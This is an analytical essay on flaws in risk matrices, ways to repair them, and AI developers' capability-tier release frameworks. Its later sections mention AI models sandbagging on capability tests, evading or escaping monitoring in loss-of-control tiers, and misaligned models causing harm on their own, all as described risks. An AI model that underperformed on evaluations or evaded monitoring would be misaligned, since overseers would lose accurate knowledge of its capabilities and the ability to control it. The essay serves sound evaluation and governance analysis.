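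Cox's best-known figure is that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. *Risk matrices* (Pickering and Cowley, 2010) gives his calculation for a five-by-five grid with three red cells and 17 green ones. Only pairs with one red hazard and one green hazard are certain to be ranked correctly. If hazards fall evenly across the grid, each has a 3/25 chance of being red and a 17/25 chance of being green, which multiply to 8.2%. This counts only pairs in which the red hazard is drawn first. Counting both orders doubles the figure to 16.3%, which still leaves most pairs without a certain ranking.

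The Department of Defense's current grid meets the basic requirement that every High hazard have a larger expected loss than any Low hazard. Under the grid's dollar limits and the probabilities in its appendix, the expected loss over the chosen period of exposure is below $1,000 for a Low hazard and at least $10,000 for a High one. The middle ratings are much less reliable. A 50% chance of a $90,000 loss is rated Medium, with an expected loss of $45,000, while a two-in-a-million chance of a $10 million loss gets the higher rating of Serious, with an expected loss of $20.

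The department also breaks Cox's rule for the bottom row, because it never rates a Catastrophic hazard Low. Pickering and Cowley think such ratings can go too far, since many matrices would rate the risk of being hit by a meteorite above Low and so require some preventive action. But a developer could reasonably refuse to rate every catastrophe in the bottom row Low, because that row contains risks of 0.01% as well as risks of nearly zero. Cox's full set of requirements is convincing only to people who measure risk as likelihood times consequence. Eight to Late concedes this in reply to an engineer who objected that both quantities are really probability distributions.

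### When the worst harms are the rarest

Cox's most serious criticism is that a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than tossing a coin. This can happen when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe risks tend to be less likely.

His example is a two-by-two grid with both axes cut at 0.5. A risk that is high on both axes is rated High, one that is low on both is rated Low, and the other two cells are Medium. Now suppose that every risk satisfies the formula probability = 0.75 − consequence. Here are some of the risks on that line:

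| Consequence | Probability | Size of risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

Every Medium risk on the line is smaller than every Low risk. A risk is Low only if its consequence is between 0.25 and 0.5, because outside that range either the probability or the consequence is at least 0.5. Within the range, the size of the risk, consequence × (0.75 − consequence), is always above 0.125 and peaks at about 0.141 in the middle. Everywhere else on the line it is 0.125 or less. No risk is rated High, because both values would have to be at least 0.5 and they add up to only 0.75.

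If the risks are spread evenly along the line, two thirds of them are Medium and one third are Low. A random pair then has a 4/9 chance of containing one of each, and the matrix always puts such a pair in the wrong order. The other 5/9 of pairs have equal ratings. Following the matrix and tossing a coin for ties would rank about 28% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for tossing a coin every time.

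The example is artificial, but Vatanpour and colleagues expect frequency and severity to be negatively correlated in many, if not most, of the situations where people use matrices, because risk management has already made the most serious hazards rarer. AI risks probably follow the same pattern, with small frauds far more common than attacks on power grids.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested for this problem using real data. They took twelve infections that patients can catch from donated blood, including HIV and hepatitis, and used Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996 for how common each was. They assigned each infection a severity from 10 to 100,000 by judgement and placed it on a grid adapted from Britain's National Health Service. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). Range compression was obvious, since the risks rated low differed by a factor of 1,000. But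 the matrix did not rate any smaller risk above a larger one. Epstein-Barr virus, rated medium, had a calculated risk of 90, and the largest of the low-rated risks was 3.

To produce a reversal, the researchers had to invent data points that followed the trend in the real ones. Two invented infections rated medium had risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real one rated low had an estimated risk of 10. The test therefore confirms that reversals are possible with realistic numbers. It gives no evidence that they are frequent, and could not have given much, because it had only twelve infections and none were in the high categories. The researchers conclude that organisations should not abandon matrices entirely, but should use them to inform decisions rather than drive them.

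Weather services have had related problems with the matrices they use to issue warnings. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) propose a new method based on probabilistic forecasts, citing "potentially perverse warning outcomes" as one reason.

### Thirty papers from the oil industry

In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014) examined how often matrices from the petroleum industry have the flaws Cox described. They found 527 papers that mentioned risk matrices in the database of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, and kept those from 2000 onward that both demonstrated a matrix and promoted it as best practice. Removing repeated examples left 30, all of which broke at least one of Cox's rules. In eight, a yellow cell could contain a larger expected loss than the red cells did.

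One published matrix for drilling put all losses above $20 million in its top band, so a loss just above $20 million would get the same severity rating as one of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost from the Macondo blowout. The matrix has six bands on each axis, and its users applied it to three possible outcomes of a drilling problem. Thomas and colleagues scored these outcomes twice, first on an ascending scale, where 6 is the worst band and the highest product has priority, and then on a descending scale, where 1 is the worst band and the lowest product has priority. The expected losses below use the single values they chose for a later calculation, such as $50 million for the blowout.

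| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Ascending score | Descending score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Severe loss of drilling fluid** | 40% | $1–5m | $1.2m | 5 × 4 = 20 (first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) |
| **Well-control problem** | 10% | $5–20m | $1.25m | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) |
| **Blowout** | 5% | over $20m | $2.5m | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) |

The blowout moves from last place to first, although nobody has changed any estimate. Neither scale is the correct one. Of the 30 papers, five used descending numbers and 25 used ascending numbers. The example grid has the same weakness. With descending numbers, L1/S5 would score 4 × 1 = 4 and L3/S3 would score 2 × 3 = 6. Because lower scores mean higher risk on this scale, the rare catastrophe would have priority over the more frequent loss.

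The boundaries of the bands are just as arbitrary. Thomas and colleagues kept the lowest probability band at 1% or less and made each later boundary a fixed multiple of the one before. On the ascending scale, the well-control problem ranks first with a multiple of 2.15, last with 2.20 and second with 2.25. Its rank changes because its 10% chance and the blowout's 5% chance each lie close to a boundary, so a small change in the multiple moves one of them into a different band. The ranking was stable only when they varied the boundaries of the ascending consequence scale.

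They also measured how much scores distort size, using a "lie factor" adapted from work on misleading charts. This is the relative change in the real value divided by the relative change in the score. Between the third and fourth consequence bands of the drilling matrix, the middle value rises 380%, from $625,000 to $3 million, while the score rises by a third, so the lie factor is 11.4. In the example grid, it is 9 between the lowest and second bands on either axis, 18 between the second and third, and 27 between the third and fourth, so the distortion grows with the size of the risk.

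Thomas and colleagues conclude that companies should not use matrices "for decisions of any consequence". They concede in a footnote that a matrix may be better than doing nothing, because any method that gets people to discuss risks will help. Their sample contains only published papers that recommend matrices, so it can't be used to judge how matrices perform across the industry. But if even the papers that present matrices as best practice break the rules, it seems unlikely that ordinary companies do much better. Thomas and colleagues did not follow up any project to see whether a bad ranking led to an accident. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, the engineering society's summary of the paper, repeats its argument that those who recommend matrices bear the burden of proof.

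### How far the defence works at a gate

Cox says people can still use risk matrices, but "with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments". Talbot emphasises this sentence in his reply to the critics. He mostly accepts their findings, but objects that they study badly designed matrices. He says that hardly anyone uses a two-by-two grid, and that "blowout" has so many possible causes and consequences that no tool could rate it well. He agrees that multiplying the band numbers is a mistake, but thinks it is easy to fix.

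These are fair criticisms of some of the examples, but they don't explain the reversed ranking of risks A and B. The example grid has twenty cells with numerical limits, and the two risks have exact values. Adding the band numbers instead of multiplying them would still put B above A, by 7 to 6. Talbot also says negative correlation is a challenge for every kind of risk assessment, but in Cox's example, anyone with the probabilities and consequences could multiply them and rank every pair correctly.

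A better defence of grids is that they separate risks that lie far apart. The claim about 10% of pairs comes from a grid with equal steps and only three colours, and the example grid does much better. If two risks fall in cells at random, there is a 57% chance that the cells' ranges of expected loss don't overlap, and in every such case the larger risk has the higher score. That may well be good enough for a first list of things to work on.

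For any single risk that fits on the grid, the gate always blocks an expected loss of $100 million a year or more and never blocks one below $10 million, so it can make errors only between those limits. If risks were spread evenly over the grid, a little over one in six would fall in that range. If analysts can't estimate a likelihood to within a factor of ten, the grid's error may be no larger than the error already in their estimates, though the two can add up.

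But risks at a release gate are unlikely to be spread evenly. A developer that wants to release a model will add safeguards until the score passes, then have little reason to add more. The remaining risks will tend to collect just under the line, where risk A is. Pickering and Cowley also cite a warning that users may adjust a likelihood or consequence to get the score they want, which is easiest near a boundary. The outer limits also don't catch a risk that has been divided into several entries, because they apply to one entry at a time.

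Talbot also answers that the matrix is only one step. Under the international risk management standard ISO 31000, managers decide how to spend money in the later evaluation step, not from the matrix. A manager who looked again at A and B would probably notice the $9 billion and correct the ranking. A rule that a score of 10 stops the release removes this second look, because the score then serves as the evaluation.

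Pickering and Cowley point out that people who know both the likelihood and the consequence of their risks don't need a matrix to rank them, since they can multiply the two. The team in the example could have compared $81 million with $12.1 million and ignored the cells. However, a grid is most attractive when a team can choose a band but can't give a number. The team would then know only that one risk is in L2/S4 and the other is in L3/S4, and couldn't tell that the matrix ranks them in the wrong order.

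## Repairs to the grid and other ways to score

Risks A and B are in the same severity column of the example grid, and B is in the higher likelihood row. *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* (Goerlandt and Reniers, 2016) reports that Nijs Jan Duijm, a researcher at the Technical University of Denmark, recommended in 2015 that ratings rise steadily with both likelihood and consequence. Under any such rule, B's cell must rate at least as high as A's, so new scores or colours can at best produce a tie. To put A first, a team has to change the bands or use the estimates themselves.

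### Logarithmic bands with added numbers

On a logarithmic scale, every band covers the same ratio, such as a factor of ten. The example grid already works this way, and so do many safety grids. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* explains that neighbouring bands usually differ by a factor of ten, so lines of constant risk run diagonally across the grid.

With such bands, a team should add the band numbers instead of multiplying them. Each band number is a rounded logarithm, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original values. Adding removes the bias against rare catastrophes. In the previous section, a 0.09% chance of a $90 billion loss scored below a 1.1% chance of an $11 million loss. Adding the band numbers gives scores of 6 and 5, which correctly ranks the $90 billion risk higher.

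A and B are still reversed, at 6 and 7. The release decisions don't change, because a limit of 7 on the sums blocks the same six cells as a limit of 10 on the products. But the possible error is much smaller. The expected losses for scores of 6 and 7 overlap only between $10 million and $100 million a year, so a risk that scores 6 can be up to almost ten times as large as one that scores 7. Risks whose scores are two points apart can't be in the wrong order. For example, the range for 8 begins at $100 million, where the range for 6 ends.

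Narrower bands reduce the error further. If each band is half as wide on the logarithmic scale, it covers a factof about 3.2, the square root of ten. The row for 1% to 10% then becomes two rows, one for 1% to about 3.2% and one for about 3.2% to 10%.

| Each band covers a factor of | Cells | Score of A | Score of B | Largest possible reversal | Largest difference hidden by a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
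| **10** | 20 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 10 times | 100 times |
| **3.2** | 80 | 4 + 8 = 12 | 5 + 7 = 12 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| **1.8** | 320 | 8 + 16 = 24 | 9 + 13 = 22 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |

With 80 cells, the losses from A and B now fall in different bands, so A gets a point for severity that offsets B's point for likelihood, and the two tie. With 320 cells, A scores higher.

The limits in the table come from rounding. Putting a risk in a band discards its position within the band, which can vary by almost a full step on each axis. Two risks with the same score can therefore differ by almost two steps, and a risk can be almost one step larger than another that scores a point more. These limits hold only if every band has an upper bound. In the drilling matrix that put all losses above $20 million in one band, a lower-scoring risk could be larger than a higher-scoring one by any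 amount.

Narrower bands also make a gate more accurate. With 80 cells and a limit of 12, the gate blocks every expected loss of about $32 million or more and passes every one below $10 million, so it blocks both A and B. But the estimates have to be good enough to justify the extra rows. With 320 cells, an estimate off by a factor of ten puts a risk four rows from where it belongs.

*Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) uses a hypothetical example to show that logarithmic axes separate hazards better than linear ones when the risks vary greatly in size. People may still find such scales hard to read. The Winton Centre, a University of Cambridge group that studies how to communicate risk, designed a logarithmic grid whose cells get bigger as the risk increases. People using it to compare risks answered only 11 of 18 questions correctly, though this was better than the 7 of 18 with an ordinary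 matrix. The UK government used a grid of this shape in its 2020 National Risk Register.

### Choosing the colour of each cell

Another repair keeps the bands but chooses each cell's colour by calculation. Cox's requirements rule out bad colourings, and the best of the remaining ones for a particular organisation depends on which risks it faces and how serious each kind of error would be.

Suppose a company wants to block any risk with an expected loss above $32 million a year, and that risks are spread evenly within each cell on a logarithmic scale. One risk in eight exceeds the limit in A's cell (L2/S4), and seven in eight exceed it in B's cell (L3/S4). Marking A's cell as a go and B's as a no-go therefore causes the fewest errors, so A passes and B fails. The same calculation for the other cells gives the colours the example grid already has.

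The result changes if one kind of error is worse than the other. If a wrong release is ten times as bad as a wrong refusal, a cell should be a no-go whenever more than one in eleven of its risks exceeds the limit. L2/S4 and the three other cells whose band numbers add up to 6 then become no-gos, and the company blocks both A and B. The estimates are the same as before, but the company has now stated how much worse it considers a wrong release. Choosing the colours by eye leaves that judgement unstated.

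This method still can't distinguish between risks in the same cell, and it requires a good idea of how risks are distributed. If risks collect just under the line, as they tend to at a gate, far more than one in eight of those in L2/S4 will exceed the limit. *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009), another post on the Eight to Late blog, quotes a passage in which Cox thought that statistical tools could help design optimal matrices where data are plentiful. The post adds that anyone who has the full distributions no longer needs a matrix. AI developers have no such data on catastrophes, so they would have to assume a distribution, as in the example above.

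### Borda ranking

Engineers later adapted the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method, to separate risks that share a rating. The team ranks its risks twice, once by likelihood and once by severity. With N risks, each risk scores N minus its rank on each scale, and the risk with the highest total comes first. Risks that tie on a scale each get the average of their ranks.

If the team ranks A and B by their bands, the two tie on severity and B ranks higher on likelihood. B gets 1.5 points and A gets 0.5, so the order is still wrong. If the team uses the exact estimates, A is first on severity, B is first on likelihood, and the two tie with one point each.

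A third risk can break this tie in either direction. Let C be a 0.5% chance of a $3 billion loss, and let D be a 1% chance of a $500 million loss. Neither has anything to do with A or B. The table gives the points for likelihood and then for severity:

| Risks on the list | A | B | Third risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A and B** | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | none | tie |
| **A, B and C** | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | A first |
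| **A, B and D** | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 0 = 1 | B first |

C's loss is between those of A and B, so A is two places ahead of B on severity instead of one. D's likelihood is between theirs, so B is also two places ahead of A on likelihood instead of one. In general, A's lead over B is the number of other risks between them on severity minus the number between them on likelihood. The sizes of the gaps don't matter. A's loss is eight times B's, but if no other risk's loss falls between them, this counts for no more than the difference between likelihoods of 0.9% and 1.1%.

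Borda ranking reduces the number of ties, but the order of two risks can depend on which other risks are on the list. A team could therefore change a risk's priority by adding or removing a minor entry, perhaps without noticing. Like any ranking, Borda ranking also can't serve as a release rule on its own.

### Cells that express aversion to catastrophe

Adding the band numbers implies that a loss ten times as large is exactly ten times as bad. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, objects that matrix scores leave out how the decision-maker feels about the possible losses. Ruan, Yin and Frangopol (2015), in *Risk Matrix Integrating Risk Attitudes Based on Utility Theory*, propose including these feelings by using questionnaires to work out each decision-maker's utility function, which gives a value to every outcome. They use this function to draw curves connecting risks the person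 considers equally bad, then convert the curves into matrix cells.

A simple version for the example grid needs only one question: what yearly chance of a $30 billion loss would be as bad as a 30% chance of a $300 million loss? Someone who cares only about expected loss will answer 0.3%. Someone who particularly fears catastrophes might answer 0.03%. For that person, a loss 100 times as large is 1,000 times as bad, so badness rises with the loss to the power of 1.5. The score on the grid is then the likelihood band plus 1.5 times the severity band.

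L2/S5 now scores 9.5 and L4/S3 scores 8.5, so the rarer but larger loss takes priority. Koessler and Schuett wanted this order, but here it follows from a stated preference. The scores also show an inconsistency in the original rule. L1/S5 also scores 8.5, so a company with this preference should treat it like L4/S3, but the example grid passes L1/S5 and blocks L4/S3.

The new formula still scores A below B, with 8 points against 9. By the company's own standard, this mistake is worse than before. With the exact figures and the same power of 1.5, A is about 19 times as bad as B, compared with nearly seven times by expected loss.

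The choice of utility function is also disputable. Wall prefers one based on experiments in how people choose, where people tend to take risks when they face losses. In his illustration, badness rises with the loss to the power of 0.7, so a loss ten times as large is only about five times as bad. A grid based on that function would give catastrophes less weight than one based on expected loss. The function may describe many managers accurately, but that is a poor reason to use it for harms that fall mostly on people outside the company. A questionnaire given only to executives has a similar problem.

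### Points and boxes on continuous axes

A team that has numerical estimates can plot them on a diagram with logarithmic axes and no cells. A and B are then two points, and all risks with the same expected loss lie on a straight diagonal line. If the company draws its limit at $30 million a year, A is above the line and B is below it. The diagram puts the two in the right order and removes the range compression. Duijm recommends continuous diagrams for these reasons. Ordinary matrices are still the most widely used approach, however, according to *Hagenberg Risk Management Process (Part 1)* (2026), which proposes circular heatmaps.

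A point can look more certain than it is, so Duijm suggests drawing a box around it to show where the true value may be. Suppose the likelihood and the loss could each be as little as a third of the estimate or as much as three times it. A's box then covers likelihoods from 0.3% to 2.7% and losses from $3 billion to $27 billion, so its expected loss is between $9 million and $729 million. B's is between $1.3 million and $109 million. A is probably the larger risk, but the ranges overlap, so B could be larger.

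Both boxes also cross the $30 million line, so the company has to decide in advance whether the middle of a box or its worst corner must be below the line. If it uses the worst corner, both risks fail the test. Goerlandt and Reniers point out that Duijm doesn't specify what the edges of a box represent. A box could be drawn to contain the true value half the time or 95% of the time, and the company would have to specify which in its release rule.

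Goerlandt and Reniers also warn that an average can be very misleading when the possible losses are heavily skewed. They suggest adding a box plot that marks the median, the quartiles and the extremes. For example, the attack in the previous section was equally likely to cause $200 million or $3 billion in damage. A team could enter it once, with a bar from the smaller loss to the larger, instead of choosing between an average and two separate entries. An exceedance curve gives more detail by showing how often losses of at least a given size are expected.

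With continuous axes, a team can still split one risk into ten smaller ones that all fall below the line. The axes also add no information, so if the team knows only that a risk belongs in L2/S4, its box is the size of that cell. Even then, the diagram shows that the $30 million line runs through the box and the risk could be above or below the limit, which a colour or score would hide.

### A third rating for strength of knowledge

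Two risks can have the same estimated chance of 1% a year when one estimate comes from long records and the other from a guess. The risk researcher Terje Aven and his colleagues therefore add a rating for the strength of the knowledge behind each estimate. This rating appears alongside likelihood and severity, whereas Koessler and Schuett would replace likelihood with vulnerability.

Flage and Aven (2009) rate knowledge as strong if the assumptions are very reasonable, reliable data are plentiful, experts broadly agree, and the phenomena are well understood. They rate it as weak if one or more of these conditions clearly fails, for instance because there are no data. Anything in between is medium.

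These definitions overlap, because a single clear failure is enough for a weak rating but could also count as "in between". Goerlandt and Reniers went through the 16 possible combinations of good and poor evidence and found that 14 could be rated either medium or weak. A later version requires all four conditions to fail before knowledge is rated weak. This removes the ambiguity but rates all 14 combinations medium, so the rating is much less useful.

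Suppose A is an attack on a power grid, with no past cases and little agreement among experts, and B is a type of fraud with good records. A is then L2/S4 with weak knowledge, and B is L3/S4 with strong knowledge. The knowledge rating doesn't change their order, but it gives the people at the gate a reason to be more suspicious of A's score. A company could also raise the likelihood by one band whenever knowledge is weak. A would then move to L3/S4, and both risks would be no-go. The same rule would block a release with a poorly understood 0.11% annual chance of a $1.1 billion loss, even though the expected loss is only $1.2 million a year.

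Under the original definition, knowledge about nearly every catastrophic AI risk would count as weak because there are hardly any data. Goerlandt and Reniers propose a more detailed version that rates data, models, expert judgements and assumptions separately, and can do so once for likelihood and once for consequences. Their example is shipping, where engineers can accurately simulate the damage from a collision but the chance of one is highly uncertain. For the hospital attack, a developer might have strong data on how often its filter fails but only weak judgements about how many criminals will try to get past it. Separate ratings let the decision-maker choose how much to trust each kind of evidence.

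Some of the ratings still rely on doubtful arithmetic. Goerlandt and Reniers rate an assumption by how many peers would make it and how much it affects the results. They then average the two ratings, which is a convention, like multiplying band numbers. As a result, an assumption that only half of the peers would make counts as strong if it has only a local influence on the results.

They also recommend showing how far the result could change if an assumption were wrong. This may be the most useful part of the method for AI releases. For the hospital attack, it would show the likelihood rising from 0.5% back to 5% a year if the safeguards stopped working.

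### Risk reduced per dollar

Some critics of matrices would rank the possible safeguards instead of the risks. Suppose one safeguard would halve the chance of A at a cost of $2 million a year, and another would halve the chance of B for $100,000. The first reduces expected loss by $40.5 million, or about $20 for each dollar spent. The second reduces it by only $6 million, but by about $60 for each dollar spent. A company with a small budget should buy the second safeguard first, even though B is the smaller risk.

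That ranking helps the company spend its money well, but it doesn't set the limit that a release gate needs. After buying both safeguards, the company still has an expected loss of about $47 million a year from the two risks, and the ranking doesn't show whether that loss is acceptable. A ranking by value for money can also hide the strongest reason to refuse a release, because a catastrophic risk that nobody knows how to reduce never appears near the top of a list of safeguards.

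Wall keeps these two decisions separate. A manager first determines whether the risk of doing nothing is significant, and only then looks for the option that reduces it most within the budget. A company could include "do not release" among its options and count the lost revenue and benefits as its cost. The comparison would then inform the release decision, but it would be a full cost-benefit analysis, and someone would have to put a price on the harm to outsiders.

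### Use on AI risks

The AI schemes described earlier contain only parts of these methods. The third factor in NVIDIA's score doesn't measure the quality of the evidence, and the score's frequency points don't form a logarithmic scale. Cohere explains its ratings, which gives readers some idea of the evidence, but it doesn't rate how strong that evidence is. Neither company's published scheme uses Borda ranks, utility-based cells or a continuous diagram. Koessler and Schuett's untested proposal to give severity more weight resembles a simple version of the utility method. The European Code of Practice comes closest to a continuous diagram, since one of its examples pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros, which could be drawn as a box.

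The demonstrations of the repaired methods come from outside AI. Wall uses earthquake damage as an example, Goerlandt and Reniers refer to shipping accidents, and Levine uses hypothetical hazards. Thomas and colleagues looked for published scientific studies showing that any risk matrix improves real decisions and found none, according to a summary from SPE, the petroleum engineers' society. The Winton Centre's result is encouraging, but its participants compared risks in exercises and didn't have to decide whether to release anything. Krisper would replace matrices with fully quantitative methods instead of repairing them.

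## The case for capability tiers

All the methods described so far, including the repaired grids, need an estimate of how likely a harm is. Most leading AI developers instead base their release decisions on capability thresholds. A model that crosses a threshold moves into a higher tier and needs stronger safeguards.

The main argument for capability tiers is that developers can test capability before release. A developer can give a model a set of hacking tasks or problems in laboratory work, count the successes, and repeat the tests on the next model. It can't count AI-assisted pandemics, because none has occurred.

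According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tries to measure what a determined attacker could get out of a model by testing a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). The tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the idea to the release of the agent. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and sets in advance the scores that suggest a threshold may have been reached. It can add "deep dives", such as having human experts try to draw out dangerous abilities, or laboratory studies.

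Capability tiers also avoid two weaknesses of the example grid. A team can't pass the gate by dividing the hospital attack into ten entries, because the number of scenarios it lists doesn't change whether the model can carry out the attack. And because OpenAI tests the model without its refusals, adding a filter doesn't lower the model's tier, and the team has to show separately that the filter works.

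### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A category qualifies if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. OpenAI must be able to measure the capability that leads to the harm, and the path to harm must be plausible, although the criteria set no minimum likelihood. The harm must also be severe, impossible with the tools available in about 2021, and either immediate or beyond remedy. OpenAI defines "severe" harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which exceeds the top band of the example grid.

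Each category has two thresholds:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| **Biological and chemical** | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, makes a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
| **Cybersecurity** | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
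| **AI self-improvement** | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability tiers. High capabilities significantly increase an existing route to severe harm, while Critical capabilities create a new route with no ready precedent. Before OpenAI releases a High model, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. For a Critical model, they must also do so during development, and OpenAI undertakes to halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. In 2025 OpenAI dropped two lower tiers, Low and Medium, because it didn't use them in its work.

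Once a model reaches the High capability level, OpenAI writes a report listing the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the residual risk. OpenAI can argue that malicious users can't get past the model's refusals, that monitoring will stop them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. It makes separate arguments about a misaligned model that might cause the harm by itself.

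The required safeguards also depend partly on competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, conclude that relaxing them doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards would also have to remain stronger than the competitor's. The capability threshold would stay the same, but a model could pass with weaker safeguards than before.

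In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised to "evolve" this framework to cover safeguards in training as well as deployment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company thinks the document, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from research to release, but a new version of the framework does not seem to have appeared by late November. The April 2025 thresholds therefore still seem to apply. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but the first, Astra, did so in September.

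### The three tiers for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to meet its obligations under Californian and European law. The company said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new document has three tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

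| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber offence** | Gives help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help with known methods of attack | Gives small organisations substantial help by removing bottlenecks, as under High | Same as Critical |
| **CBRN** | Gives little advantage over a search engine, or minor help, or lowers barriers for experts | Same as High | Same as Critical |
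| **Loss of control** | Completes complex tasks below expert level and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Broadly equals an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade many kinds of monitoring | Exceeds the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably detect evasion |

OpenAI describes the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except those for self-improvement. It has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, and thinks monitoring after release may work better for this risk than testing before it. This limits the case for tiers, because a test can show whether a model writes persuasive text, but the harm depends heavily on who uses the text, on how many people, and for how long.

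The cyber and CBRN tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* repeat the thresholds in the older Preparedness Framework almost word for word, but they apply to much smaller harms. The newer framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The dollar figure is more than a hundred times lower than the Preparedness Framework's. A model might be able to help cause a $1 billion loss well before it could help cause a $300 billion one, so one would expect the lower bar to come with lower capability thresholds. Using the same thresholds for both suggests that OpenAI did not calculate them from either amount.

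OpenAI also says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm for these three risks. It uses the tiers to do this "where appropriate and practicable", and the document contains no probability scale and no figures. A reader can learn that a model is in Tier 2 for cyber offence, but not whether OpenAI thinks this means one major attack in five years or one in five hundred years.

### Treating a threshold as crossed when it cannot be ruled out

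Capability tests have errors too, so a developer needs a rule for unclear results. It could treat a threshold as crossed only when the evidence shows that the model has reached it. OpenAI says it has sometimes applied a safety margin instead, treating models as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence.

Suppose a developer decides that a model crosses the threshold if it can complete half of all hacking tasks of a certain kind. In testing, the model completes 10 out of 25, or 40%. With so few tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 59% (a 95% confidence interval). The developer will treat the model as below the threshold if its policy requires proof that the model has crossed, but as having crossed if its policy requires ruling that out. If the model instead completes 40 out of 100 tasks, the range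 narrows to between 31% and just under 50%, and the developer can barely rule out that it has crossed.

Placing a model in the higher tier when its capabilities are uncertain puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer and gives it a reason to test more. If the higher tier applied only to models with proven dangerous capabilities, a company could keep a model in a lower tier by testing it less.

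A confidence interval accounts only for chance in the choice of tasks. The model might do much better next month with a new scaffold, or it might be sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). OpenAI therefore treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on capability, and somebody still has to judge how much better the model could do. OpenAI uses some tests only as evidence that a model lacks a capability. A model that fails a necessary step of an attack probably can't complete the attack, but a model that passes the step may still fail at the rest.

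OpenAI applied the rule to its Astra model in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. After 25 days of further work, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on one public test of exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen those problems in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and also had experts assess the model on a hardened browser and operating system. The cautious first answer was right in this case, but one case can't show how often the rule produces false alarms.

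OpenAI says it has followed the rule, which is weaker than committing to follow it every time. The rule also sets no confidence level. A developer that requires 99% confidence will put many more models in the higher tier than one that accepts 80%, yet both could say they had ruled out that a lower-tier model reaches the threshold.

### Thresholds at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic's thresholds cover similar dangers to OpenAI's but are set at different points. In March 2025 Anthropic added a CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. OpenAI's High threshold concerns people with basic training, and its Critical threshold concerns experts or fully automated work, so neither refers to states. Also in March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two. The lower was the ability to fully automate entry-level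 research work, and the higher was the ability to dramatically accelerate progress. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes a table of capability thresholds in the company's recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ most clearly on self-improvement. Anthropic's threshold is reached when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which capabilities improve, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The comparable threshold for OpenAI's Critical level is five times the 2024 pace. If AI tools made research three times as fast, a company would be past Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's, assuming both used the same baseline.

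In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met its threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. Zinner points out that a day earlier Anthropic had published an assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment is about a single model, while the decision is about the direction of the company's research.

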